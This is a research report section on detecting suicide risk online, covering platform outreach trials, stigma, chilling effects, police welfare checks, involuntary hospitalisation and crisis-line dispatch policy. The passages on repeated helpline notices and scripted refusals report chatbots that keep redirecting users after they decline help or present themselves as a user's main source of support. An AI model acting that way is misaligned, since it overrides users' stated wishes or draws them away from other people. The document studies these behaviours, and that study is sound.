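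### Prompts and messages on online platforms

The trial closest to a platform's own situation took place on Koko, an app where users help one another with stressful situations. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) randomised 39,450 people as they opened accounts, relying on the app's terms of service for consent. Software then flagged 1,580 of them for posts that suggested a crisis, with human moderators handling the less certain cases. Morris co-founded Koko.

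Every flagged user saw a list of crisis services. The treatment group also had to say how likely they were to use these services, and only about a fifth answered "very likely". The others could pick from a menu of reasons for hesitating. The most common were that they just wanted to chat (53 per cent) and that they didn't want the police called (43 per cent). They then saw a short text about the reason they had chosen. Users who didn't want the police called, for instance, read that less than 1 per cent of helpline calls lead to an emergency response.

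Several hours later, Koko asked flagged users whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who answered, 49 per cent of the treatment group and 40 per cent of the control group said yes. But nearly 60 per cent of flagged users never answered. If none of them had tried a service, the figures would be 21 and 16 per cent.

Both groups received unrequested contact, so the trial tested only the extra prompt, not whether flagging people and listing helplines does any good. The result also relies on users' own reports, and Jaroszewski and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt better or harmed themselves less.

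About 18 per cent of flagged users said that Koko had misread them and that they were not in crisis. Yet 41 per cent of those in this group who answered the later question said they had used a crisis service, so some of these cases may not have been false alarms. Some users may have denied being in crisis for the same reasons that keep people from calling a helpline.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a Dutch trial modelled on Koko's that recorded whether people clicked through to a helpline instead of asking them. The trial recruited 1,222 visitors to the helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little wish to make contact, and randomised them to a message tailored to their reason for holding back or to general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33 per cent of those given the tailored message clicked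 through, compared with 36 per cent of those given general advice. The tailored message did raise people's stated likelihood of getting in touch later.

The two results are compatible, since Koko asked people about the following hours and the Dutch researchers counted immediate clicks. Still, the benefit appeared only in self-reports. The Dutch participants had also chosen to visit a suicide prevention site, unlike most users flagged by a social network.

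### Messages from strangers on Weibo

Studies of direct messages have included more people but had no comparison groups. Liu and colleagues used software to find suicidal comments on Weibo. Between July 2017 and July 2018, they sent 24,727 messages to the 12,486 people who had written the comments. Each message offered sympathy, details of hospitals and hotlines, a questionnaire and the chance to write to a counsellor. About 44 per cent of recipients filled in the questionnaire or replied to a counsellor.

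This response shows that many people will engage with a stranger's offer. Liu and colleagues compare it with surveys in which about 5 per cent of college students had sought professional help, but answering a message takes much less effort than seeing a therapist. They also report that 69 per cent of respondents found the approach acceptable. That figure comes from 1,403 valid questionnaires, about one for every nine people contacted, and people who resented the message probably ignored it. The figure also includes anyone who chose the midpoint of a seven-point scale or higher.

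Liu and colleagues looked for an effect on distress by comparing users' posts from the month before and the month after their exchange with a counsellor. Words about death fell from 0.37 to 0.31 per cent of the text. Words about the future increased so slightly that both figures round to 0.34 per cent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain these changes, since they had selected users who had just written about suicide.

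The Tree Hole volunteers claim much more. *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network "temporarily prevented" 3,629 potential suicides between July 2018 and December 2020. The network's program grades comments from 0 to 10, and volunteers respond to those graded 6 or above, which mention a plan or a method. They write privately to the person who posted the comment and, if it is graded 8 or above, also try to trace the person's family and friends.

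The figure of 3,629 comes from forms in which the volunteers graded their own work. It includes 1,969 cases in which a volunteer exchanged several messages with someone and judged that the person's mood had improved. The same person may be counted more than once, because several volunteers often work on a case and each fills in a form. From January 2019 to March 2020 the volunteers reported contact with 7,844 people, while the program flagged only 3,236 users over a slightly longer period.

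Even without double counting, the total of 3,629 would overstate the number of lives saved. McHugh and colleagues found a death rate of 0.3 per cent among people with suicidal thoughts outside psychiatric care. At that rate, about 11 of the 3,629 people would have died without help. The people the volunteers contact are probably at much higher risk, but even at ten times that rate, only about 110 would have died. The volunteers may well have saved some lives, but nobody can say how many without a comparison group.

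### What the studies measured

Sorted by outcome, the evidence thins out as the outcome becomes more serious.

| Contact | Comparison | Use of services | Distress or suicidal thoughts | Attempts or self-harm | Suicide deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief help after an attempt (Homan and colleagues) | Randomised | No clear effect | Slightly lower | Fewer attempts; self-harm unclear | Not pooled |
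| REACH VET | Similar patients, before and during the programme | More appointments, fewer admissions | Not measured | Fewer recorded attempts | No clear effect |
| Offer of care management | Randomised | Not a trial outcome | Not a trial outcome | No clear effect | Too few to tell |
| Offer of online skills training | Randomised | Not a trial outcome | Not a trial outcome | More self-harm | Too few to tell |
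| Koko's extra prompt | Randomised | More reported use of crisis services | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Tailored message on Dutch helpline site | Randomised | No more clicks to the helpline | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Weibo messages | None | Many replies | Slightly fewer words about death | Not measured | Not measured |
| Tree Hole | None | Not measured | Volunteers' own judgement | Not measured | Not measured |

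A programme that more people take up does not necessarily do more to prevent self-harm. In the outreach trial, more patients took up skills training than care management, but skills training was followed by more self-harm. A company that judged its outreach by clicks or replies would have preferred the programme with the worse outcome.

Gambling operators can more easily measure whether contact helps, because their accounts can show how much a customer stakes before and after it, even if the customer never replies. Jonsson and colleagues (2019) tested phone calls and letters to high-spending online gamblers in Norway. A social network has no comparable record of self-harm, and a user who stops posting may have recovered, left the site or died.

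The largest platforms appear to have published no outcome data. Meta has said how often it alerts emergency services, but not what happened to the people it reported. There also seem to be no published results for Meta's alerts to parents, OpenAI's Trusted Contact or the helpline banner in Claude. Earlier reviews found a similar gap. *Information and Communication Technology Use in Suicide Prevention* (Rassy, Bardon and colleagues, 2021) covered studies from 2013 to 2018 and concluded that little was known about whether detection software led more people to seek help. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour* (Shoib, Chandradasa and colleagues, 2022) searched the literature up to October 2021 and noted a lack of quantitative studies of prevention on Facebook.

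Large platforms have enough users to run such studies. Koko enrolled 39,450 people in about six weeks, using a tool it already had for testing features such as the app's colours. A bigger company could randomise users between two versions of a helpline notice, then measure their distress and use of services. Deaths would be much harder to study. The company would probably need more users than Dent and colleagues' 1.4 million, because their patients were at unusually high risk, and it would have to match accounts to death records.

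## How can a supportive message or a label do harm?

The outreach trial found more self-harm among patients offered skills training, but it could not establish why. A helpline notice is much less demanding than a course, and it probably does no harm to most people who see it. But far more people receive notices than police visits. If the company in the worked example showed a notice for every flag, more than 11,000 people in each million would see one every week, most of them because of a false alarm. If notices harmed only 1 in 100 of those people, that would still be about 113 people a week.

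### Stigma

Stigma is the loss of standing that a label brings, in other people's eyes or the person's own. A supportive message can have this effect because it reveals to users what the platform has concluded about them. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of how people experience chatbots' refusals and redirections, one participant found the advice to see a doctor "infantilizing" because any adult knows that doctors exist. A mental health professional in the same study expected that someone who already felt hopeless would conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a research review, cites focus groups in which people aged 16 to 25 named labels such as "risk" as a barrier to disclosing suicidal thoughts.

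Careful wording can avoid some of this harm. A template in *Communicating with users in distress*, guidance from the British helpline charity Samaritans, begins with the observation that it sounds as if the user is going through a difficult time. This describes the user's situation without putting them in a category.

A stored record can do harm long after the message was sent. Marks, in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), writes that doctors may withhold pain medication from patients labeled "high risk" for fear of an overdose, and that a diagnosis of suicidal thoughts may affect how other doctors treat the patient years later. A doctor who thinks the label is wrong may still hesitate to override it, because a malpractice claim could follow if the patient then attempted suicide.

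These examples come from medicine. A doctor would normally see a social network's flag only if the company shared it, sold it or lost it in a data breach, so the danger depends largely on what the company keeps. Marks accepts that a gentle response, such as a referral to a counselling centre, may do little harm even when the flag is wrong. Greg Simon, of the outreach trial, compares a false flag to a false blind-spot warning in a car, which at most makes the driver miss an exit. Marks thinks the comparison mostly fails for suicide prediction, but it fits a notice that leaves no record.

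Other people can also draw conclusions from a flag. A colleague who sees a helpline banner on a shared screen may assume that the user is suicidal, even if the user was writing a short story. An alert to a teenager's parents is meant to tell them that the platform suspects a risk.

### Unwanted discovery

Some harms arise only when the flag is wrong. A participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* was talking to a chatbot about how alcohol affects people as they age when it replied that it could not give medical advice. The participant stopped feeling that the chatbot was on their side and began to wonder what would happen to the information. Software may also correctly recognise suicidal thoughts but misjudge why someone is writing about them. In *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being*, Burr, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) discuss clinicians who find suicidal posts by their patients. Writing such a post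 can be therapeutic, and software may be unable to distinguish this kind of disclosure from a warning of self-harm. A clinician who intervenes may then cross boundaries that the patient had taken for granted.

Other harms occur even when the flag is right. One is intrusion, which means acting on something a person revealed where they did not expect anyone to act on it. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason for turning to a chatbot instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62 per cent), and 21 per cent feared what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after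 their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. An accurate flag that led to an admission would bring about what this person feared.

Better software reduces false alarms but doesn't prevent intrusion, because a more sensitive detector would find more of the people who had chosen not to tell anyone.

A message that someone resents at first does not always harm them. Another participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* was angry and sad when ChatGPT urged them to seek help, but later decided that it was right. This participant lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow than it would be for many others.

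### The chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people say less, or seek less help, because they expect someone to be watching. Applied to suicide detection, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some people write about suicidal thoughts online because they expect nobody to act on what they write.
2. When they learn that software scans their words, they lose that expectation.
3. Some of them then stop writing or disguise what they mean, so the monitoring hides people it was supposed to find.

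Research on therapy strongly supports the first step. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even for disclosing mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

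*Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) reports that 31 per cent of 547 therapy clients had at some time lied to their therapist about suicidal thoughts. Blanchard analysed answers from 107 people who had concealed such thoughts. They most commonly felt conflicted about doing so, but many also felt safe or in control. The sample included few men or members of minorities, and Blanchard could not tell how many of these people were at serious risk.

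Some people who hide suicidal thoughts are clearly at risk. NEJM Journal Watch summarises interviews with 26 people who attempted suicide within 60 days of denying suicidal thoughts at a clinical visit. Some had concealed their thoughts because they feared the clinician would overreact, for instance by immediately suggesting hospital. Others had no suicidal thoughts until after the visit, when they were under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

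Younger people report similar fears. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a survey of young people in contact with mental health professionals, 26 per cent cited worries about confidentiality as a reason for not disclosing. One student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* did not open up to a university counsellor because they were studying away from their home state and did not know its reporting laws.

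*I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, describes a case that more closely resembles an automated flag. A woman who had answered a screening questionnaire worried that the results would get her committed, so she played down her thoughts of self-harm, although she had no plan to act on them. The screening had detected her distress but made her less candid in the conversation that followed.

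People may also be franker with software than with a clinician. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60 per cent of those who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Improved mood may explain some of these denials but seems unlikely to explain so many.

There is much less evidence for the second and third steps. A therapist can start the process of hospitalising someone, while most platforms show most flagged users only a notice. Therapy clients also know someone is listening, but platform users may not know about the scanning or may forget it. Many people still discuss suicide with ChatGPT, although OpenAI has publicly described its detection systems. Monitoring has therefore not silenced everyone, but we can't tell from this how many people now keep quiet. None of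 the studies above compared what people wrote before and after a platform began to monitor them.

Users do not seem to object to detection in itself. On a five-point scale, participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey rated the importance of crisis detection at 4.16 on average and openness about the limits of privacy at 4.34. They were more divided about what should happen next. When they ranked six possible replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts, 22 per cent put an immediate connection to a human first and 25 per cent put it last.

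Varadarajan and colleagues also calculated how strongly each participant preferred helplines or a handover to a human over continued conversation. On a scale from −3 to 3, the score averaged 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts and 0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk. The people at highest risk were close to indifferent, not opposed, and they were ranking replies to an imagined disclosure. Still, if the prospect of escalation does silence people, on these figures it may silence those at highest risk first.

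A company's usual tests would not reveal the loss. Suppose that a fifth of the 1,500 people with signs of planning in the worked example stopped writing about their plans. The detector would still flag 90 per cent of the 1,200 who carried on, or 1,080 people, so its measured sensitivity would stay at 90 per cent. But those 1,080 are only 72 per cent of the 1,500 people at risk. The tests would leave out the 300 who stopped, because they would have written nothing for the engineers to test.

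Users might hold back less if platforms explained clearly what happens after a disclosure. Blanchard and Farber suspect that clients conceal their thoughts partly because they exaggerate the consequences of disclosure. A platform that only ever shows a notice could tell users so, but one that sometimes calls the police cannot offer the same reassurance. Fear of a police visit was a common reason for hesitation among Koko's users.

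### When moderation cuts people off

A Facebook spokesperson told Marks that the company's moderation of suicide and self-injury covers both removing posts that break its rules and responding to people who appear to be in crisis. These two aims can conflict. Removing a post may protect other users, but it also cuts the writer off from friends who might have replied, and the writer may take it as punishment for speaking up.

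In a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a refusal to continue. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* said that a refusal felt like losing a friend, and another felt shame. The second preferred a blunt refusal to a standard warning blended into a friendly reply, because the blunt refusal at least made it clear that a safety rule had taken over.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the damage a chatbot's scripted refusal can do "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They compare it to the harm a therapist does by ending treatment without warning. A clinician may restrict a patient's choices in a crisis but stays involved, whereas a scripted refusal ends the exchange. They propose that chatbots explain their limits early, acknowledge the user's distress and offer a choice of next steps. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often refusals cause lasting harm. Its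 argument concerns only how a chatbot declines dangerous requests, so the chatbot need not answer them.

### Reddit's crisis message as harassment

In March 2020 Reddit, a network of discussion forums, introduced a tool that connects users with Crisis Text Line, a text-based counselling service, according to Input's *Reddit, Crisis Text Line are joining forces to provide mental health resources*. Another user who is worried about a post triggers the tool by reporting it under "Self-harm or suicide", and Reddit then contacts the writer confidentially, according to 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media*.

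Some users reported people they disliked or disagreed with, triggering a message of concern that was meant as an insult. Know Your Meme's *Reddit Cares Abuse* dates one moderator's advice on avoiding these messages to March 2022 and describes a wave of complaints in May 2024, but it does not establish how common the practice was. Critics of Samaritans Radar, an earlier app that alerted people to worrying tweets, had feared that bullies would exploit it too.

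Confidential reporting spares a worried friend an awkward conversation, but it also hides the identity of someone who reports a user to harass them. Reddit's message includes a link for reporting abuse, and users can block the account that sends it. But someone who blocks the account to stop the harassment won't receive the message during a real crisis either. Even users who don't block it may come to read any message of concern as mockery.

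Measures against misuse can also go wrong. In *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment*, Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues (2024) examined 115 discussions among Reddit moderators and found that harassers misused many ordinary features, including the report button. One moderator tried to report an abusive comment but misunderstood the category "report abuse", which was meant for reporting people who misuse reports. The report instead targeted a fellow moderator who had already flagged the comment, and Reddit suspended that colleague.

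Software that scans posts on its own removes this opportunity for abuse, though perhaps not completely. Facebook's system also scored the comments under a post, so a group of users could in principle have raised someone's score by posting worried replies. A human reviewer might catch this, but an automatic message would go out anyway.

### Repeated helpline notices

A single helpline notice is easy to ignore, but repeated notices are more of a problem in chatbots, because they interrupt a conversation the user chose instead of a helpline. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, including those whose chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent grew frustrated with the repeated advice to call and eventually went to sleep.

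Only four of the 53 said that active suicidal thoughts had led them to the chatbot, so most of them may not have needed a helpline. About 60 per cent took a constructive step after the conversation, such as trying a coping exercise, seeking professional care or talking to someone they knew.

Varadarajan and colleagues similarly found that people whose chatbots more often suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to report contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer, however, were associated with people reporting that they had contacted someone they trusted. Participants who received more generic or repetitive replies also reported worse outcomes, even after the researchers adjusted for distress and suicidal thoughts. These findings rely on people's memories of the past year and can't show that the replies caused the outcomes.

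In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then asked to talk about medieval history. Nearly every chatbot recommended help in its first reply, but they differed widely after that. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. After the change of subject, Gemini brought up outside help again in 99 per cent of conversations.

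Giving up early and persisting both seem flawed. The chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could keep the user from turning to other people. The most persistent ones mostly repeated themselves. Only 2 per cent of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it. Koko's extra prompt did include that question. Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be, and their scripted user could not become annoyed or change its mind.

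In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of emotional dependence on companion chatbots, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures should respond to recurring patterns instead of isolated signals. If platforms applied this to suicide risk, a novelist would not get a banner for every dark scene. But it could also delay help for someone whose first message is urgent, so platforms would still need to respond immediately to explicit statements of intent.

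### Does mentioning suicide plant the idea?

There is good reason to think that the word "suicide" in a helpline notice will not give someone the idea, especially someone who has just written about it, though some people worry that raising the subject could make a person suicidal. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no evidence that asking about suicide increases suicidal thoughts, and later reviews have supported this finding.

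The finding does not rule out other harms from automated messages. The research concerned questions, usually asked by researchers or clinicians of people who had agreed to answer. An automated notice generally contains no question. It reveals that software has drawn a conclusion about the user, and there may be nobody to read a reply. Even if a message does not increase suicidal thoughts, it could make the user feel ashamed or less willing to confide in anyone again.

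The evidence applies more directly to a chatbot that asks users whether they are thinking about suicide and responds to the answer. Some of the people in Blanchard's study said direct questions from their therapist would have helped them be honest. Many of the others first wanted to know what would happen if they said yes.

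## What happens when police or emergency services are sent?

Once a company alerts emergency services, it has little control over what follows. Local police decide how to approach the user, local law sets their powers, and a hospital doctor may decide whether the user goes home.

### From the reviewer to the door

Facebook has given the fullest account of how a referral begins. A spokesperson told Marks that when a case suggests imminent danger, a specialised team reviews it again and decides whether to request a welfare check. Members of the team have worked in policing, on crisis hotlines or in social services, and they help responders find the person. The spokesperson did not give the criteria for contacting the police.

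Facebook has published less about what it tells responders. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* notes that little information is available about these visits, including whether the company shares the user's location. Officers may also not know how often Facebook's warnings are right. In the worked example, about 45 per cent of the flags that remained after human review were false.

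Police in the United States usually need a warrant to enter a home, but they can enter without one if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent physical harm. In *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Prediction*, Marks doubts that a secret algorithm of unknown accuracy gives them reasonable grounds for that belief.

Officers can often take the person to a hospital as well. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) describes how this works in Pennsylvania. A relative who wants someone examined must first persuade a county official, but a police officer can order the examination directly. An emergency doctor, who need not be a psychiatrist, must examine the person within two hours of arrival. The doctor can then have them held for up to five days without court approval.

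### How a visit can end

Facebook usually doesn't learn how a visit ended, because responders keep the outcome confidential. Most public knowledge of these visits comes from a few cases reported in the press.

*AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes press reports that in November 2018 a Facebook employee in Texas warned police in Maharashtra, India, about a 21-year-old man whose profile contained a suicide note. Mumbai police, who had legal powers to authorise psychiatric intervention against his will, went to his home. An explicit suicide note is much stronger evidence of risk than a worrying phrase.

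In another case, police in Ohio visited a woman after Facebook warned them that she might be suicidal. She told them she had no suicidal thoughts, but they said they would take her to a hospital against her will if she refused to go. Advisory Board, a healthcare research company, summarised the case from a New York Times review of four police reports.

The woman's denial does not prove that Facebook was wrong, since many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being hospitalized. But an officer who knows this has little reason to believe any denial, because a person hiding suicidal thoughts could say the same things at the door as someone who has none. A user can dismiss a mistaken helpline notice with a click, but may have to go to hospital to correct a mistaken police referral.

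Some visits end in violence. In January 2018 police in Kansas went to the home of John Albers, a high school student, after a caller reported that he had threatened to kill himself during a video chat. As Albers drove the family minivan out of the garage, an officer fired 13 shots into it and killed him. Police said the vehicle had moved towards the officer, while his mother said in a lawsuit that he was simply backing out. Four months later, officers with guns drawn entered the flat of Chelsea Manning, a former army intelligence analyst, after people reported two of her tweets. In both cases, which Marks describes, people rather than software raised the alarm, but an officer at the door may have no reason to act differently when the warning comes from a platform.

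There appears to be no national count of injuries or deaths in welfare checks. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* quotes the nearest figure, from the researchers Skorburg and Friesen. Between 2015 and early August 2020, police in the United States killed 1,362 people who were experiencing mental health issues, 23 per cent of everyone they killed. This total includes many encounters unrelated to welfare checks, and a risk per visit can't be calculated without knowing how many checks police carried out. Critics have faulted Facebook for ignoring the greater danger that police pose to Black and Indigenous people in distress.

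In some countries a visit could lead to prosecution. Marks wrote in 2019 that attempted suicide was a crime in Singapore, Malaysia, Myanmar and Brunei. Singapore and Malaysia have since repealed those laws.

### Does involuntary hospitalisation keep people safe?

Researchers cannot measure the effect of a hospital stay by comparing admitted patients with those released, because doctors try to admit the patients in the most danger. If the admitted patients did worse, the cause could be the stay or the illness that led to it.

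Emanuel and colleagues got around this problem by studying emergency departments in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the next free doctor takes the most urgent case, so chance largely decides which doctor a patient sees. They used records of 16,630 first-time examinations of adults under 65 for involuntary hospitalisation between 2014 and 2023. Doctors admitted 78 per cent of these patients overall, but the rate varied by doctor, from about 64 per cent near the bottom of the range to 93 per cent near the top.

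Suppose two such doctors each see 1,000 similar patients. One admits 640 and the other 930, so they disagree about 290 people. If three more of the second doctor's patients later die by suicide or overdose, the extra deaths must have occurred among those 290, and being admitted raised their risk by about one percentage point (3 ÷ 290).

This reasoning depends on three assumptions:

- The two doctors' patients really are similar. Emanuel and colleagues compared patients who arrived at the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day, and found that patients' recorded characteristics did not predict how strict their doctor was.
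- The stricter doctor would also admit everyone the more lenient one admits. The data were consistent with this.
- The choice of doctor affects patients only through the decision to admit them. Researchers cannot test this directly, but different doctors treat the patients once they reach the ward.

The real results were close to those in the example. In borderline cases, admission nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, from about 1.1 to 2.1 per cent. It also nearly doubled the risk of being charged with a violent crime, from 3.3 to 5.9 per cent.

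Disruption to patients' lives may explain part of the harm. Admission reduced earnings by an average of $1,128 in the following quarter and led more people who had not recently used a homeless shelter to start using one. Admission did not increase outpatient care.

The method cannot measure the effect of hospital admission on people whom every doctor would admit, because none of them went home and could be used for comparison. Admission may well save lives in these clear emergencies, and the study gives no reason to leave someone alone in the middle of a suicide attempt. But about 43 per cent of those examined were borderline cases. A person who denies any intent, and whose only known warning sign is a post, could easily be one of them.

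The results may not hold elsewhere. Doctors in the county admit an unusually large share of patients, perhaps partly because a former involuntary patient carried out a shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Where doctors admit fewer people, patients who are borderline for admission may be more seriously ill and benefit more from a hospital stay. The main estimate also combines suicides with overdoses, some of which were accidental. Among patients referred by the police, admission had no effect on violent-crime charges. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that officers may charge some of the people doctors release, which would hide an effect.

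Everyone in this comparison had already gone to hospital for an examination, so it does not show the effect of the visit itself. A second analysis comes closer by using differences among the county officials who decide whether to approve requests from family and friends. These officials also vary in strictness, and chance determines which one takes a call. Sending someone for an examination had no statistically significant effect on deaths or violent-crime charges, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

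### What crisis lines do before they send anyone

Crisis lines have had to decide whether to send help for much longer than platforms have. The largest in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor must look for the least invasive response that can keep them safe, and try to agree on it with them.

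A response planned with the person might be a written safety plan, help from a relative or a visit by a mobile crisis team, made up of mental health workers who can respond in place of the police. The counsellor must call the emergency services, with or without consent, if the person still cannot or will not act to stay safe, or if a suicide attempt is already under way. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) adds that staff should record how they tried to plan with the person before taking any involuntary step.

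Supervisors must be available at all hours and review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. Centres must also try to confirm that responders reached the person.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, by the Lifeline's director of research (Drapeau, 2024), analysed how often centres send help. In the larger of two sets of centres, 2.0 per cent of calls between 2019 and 2023 led to a dispatch (38,759 of about 1.97 million). Callers agreed to 43 per cent of these dispatches and did not agree to 42 per cent. In the remaining 14 per cent, responders could not find the person, and the records do not show whether the caller had consented.

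According to 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*, over half of dispatches happen with consent. In this dataset, that is true only after excluding the people responders could not find.

About one call in 120 therefore led to a dispatch without consent. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats routed to 988 centres between July 2022 and September 2025. At the same rate, about 160,000 of them would have led to such a dispatch. The true number could be quite different, since centres did not answer every contact and may treat texts differently from calls.

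The dispatch rate also depends on who answers the call. In a 2007 sample from four centres, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Some centres may have received more urgent calls, but Drapeau points out that counsellors can judge the same situation differently. Imminent risk requires a wish and intent to die, the means to act on it and an urgent need for action. Counsellors have to infer most of this from a conversation. Drapeau also warns that centres record cases inconsistently and that fewer of them supplied data over time.

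Still, crisis lines have two advantages over a platform reviewer who only reads a post. The first is that counsellors can talk to the person. Gould and colleagues (2016), as summarised by Drapeau, studied 491 calls from people at imminent risk. In 192 of them, or 39 per cent, counsellors judged that they had reduced the danger enough to make a rescue unnecessary. The study relied on the counsellors' own judgement, but it suggests that a company that calls the police on the basis of a post alone will send officers to some people whom a conversation could have helped. A chatbot could ask the user more questions first, and a social network could offer a chat with a counsellor.

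The second advantage is that callers have asked for help. A platform that reports a user is more like a relative who calls about someone else, and such calls are more likely to lead to help being sent without consent. Between April and September 2021, centres sent help without consent in 28 per cent of the imminent-risk calls they received from third parties, and with consent in 16 per cent. The Lifeline's policy is therefore for counsellors to try to contact the person at risk directly.

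Emergency dispatchers don't always have to send police. CrisisTalk describes a sample scheme in which dispatchers sort callers into four levels of risk. They can direct callers at the lower levels to 988 or send a mobile crisis team, while at the highest level they send traditional responders, with or without such a team. Dispatchers could handle a platform's alert the same way, but only if the company gives them enough detail to judge the danger.

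### Should anyone send help without consent?

988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges the doubts about police responses and involuntary hospitalisation but defends rescue without consent on two main grounds. The first is that people considering suicide usually remain torn about dying, and someone who calls a suicide prevention service presumably has some wish to live. The second is that distress can impair judgement, so a refusal may not reflect what the person would want when calmer.

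The argument from ambivalence is weaker for platform users than for callers. A user who posts a goodbye to friends may be hoping that someone will intervene, but a search or a private conversation with a chatbot is much less clearly a request for help. The argument from impaired judgement applies equally to both groups, although neither a counsellor nor a reviewer can easily tell how impaired someone is.

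Not sending emergency services also carries risks. Drapeau describes research by Mishara and colleagues (2007), who listened in on calls to American crisis centres and identified 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in only six cases. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor made no attempt to start a rescue. These findings led the Lifeline to write its first guidelines on imminent risk. In a later study by Gould and colleagues, emergency services went to 77 per cent of attempts in progress.

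Trans Lifeline, a hotline run by and for transgender people, takes the opposite position in *The Problem With 988* (2024). It calls for an end to all interventions without consent, drawing mainly on the experiences of people who have sought help. Its definition of informed consent requires a hotline worker to explain the risks of an intervention, offer alternatives and let the person withdraw at any time without consequences. Some critics also doubt that 988's reforms have changed much. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that a revised policy had dropped the term "active rescue" but worked much as before.

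People's later views of a rescue do not settle the dispute. Some survivors are grateful that someone stepped in, while others remember the intervention as a further trauma. Nobody can ask those who died whether they would have wanted a rescue. Emanuel and colleagues cite research finding that patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later. This could mean coercion does lasting harm, but the patients who resisted most may also have been the most determined to die.

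The prospect of a rescue can also deter people from calling. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41 per cent worried that using 988 would bring the police, and 40 per cent worried that they would have to go to hospital. These fears are far more common than actual rescues, and efforts to make rescue more reliable may add to them. In 2020 the Lifeline's administrator recommended technology to pinpoint callers' locations, which would help responders reach people they now fail to find. Critics objected that it would entrench coercion.

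Other crisis services balance these concerns differently. Samaritans has traditionally given more weight to callers' right to make their own decisions, even about suicide. Crisis Text Line, which uses software to move the highest-risk texters to the front of its queue, had sent responders to people's homes more than 11,500 times by 2018, according to Marks. Without the total number of conversations, this count cannot be compared with 988's 2 per cent.

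These differences affect chatbot users too. ChatGPT refers people in the United States to 988 and people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, so two users who disclose the same thoughts may reach services with different approaches to rescue. A helpline notice could briefly explain when the service might send police or emergency services without the user's permission.

### What platforms do when the risk is to the user

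Meta's practice is closest to 988's because Meta contacts emergency services when it sees a credible risk of suicide. When critics questioned this in 2018, a Facebook spokesperson said the company preferred to err on the side of getting resources quickly to people who needed help. That reasoning is a better justification for showing someone a helpline notice than for sending police to their home.

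In August 2025, OpenAI decided not to refer self-harm cases to the police, which put it closer to the services that require consent. It has since made an exception for under-18s. According to a statement quoted in *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, the company will try to reach the parents of a minor who shows signs of distress and, if it cannot, will contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

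OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact for adults in May 2026, and its announcement does not mention police referrals for self-harm. Before any alert is sent, ChatGPT warns the user that their chosen contact may be notified and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. OpenAI aims to complete its human review in under an hour, which may be fast enough when danger builds over several days but could be too slow for an attempt in progress.

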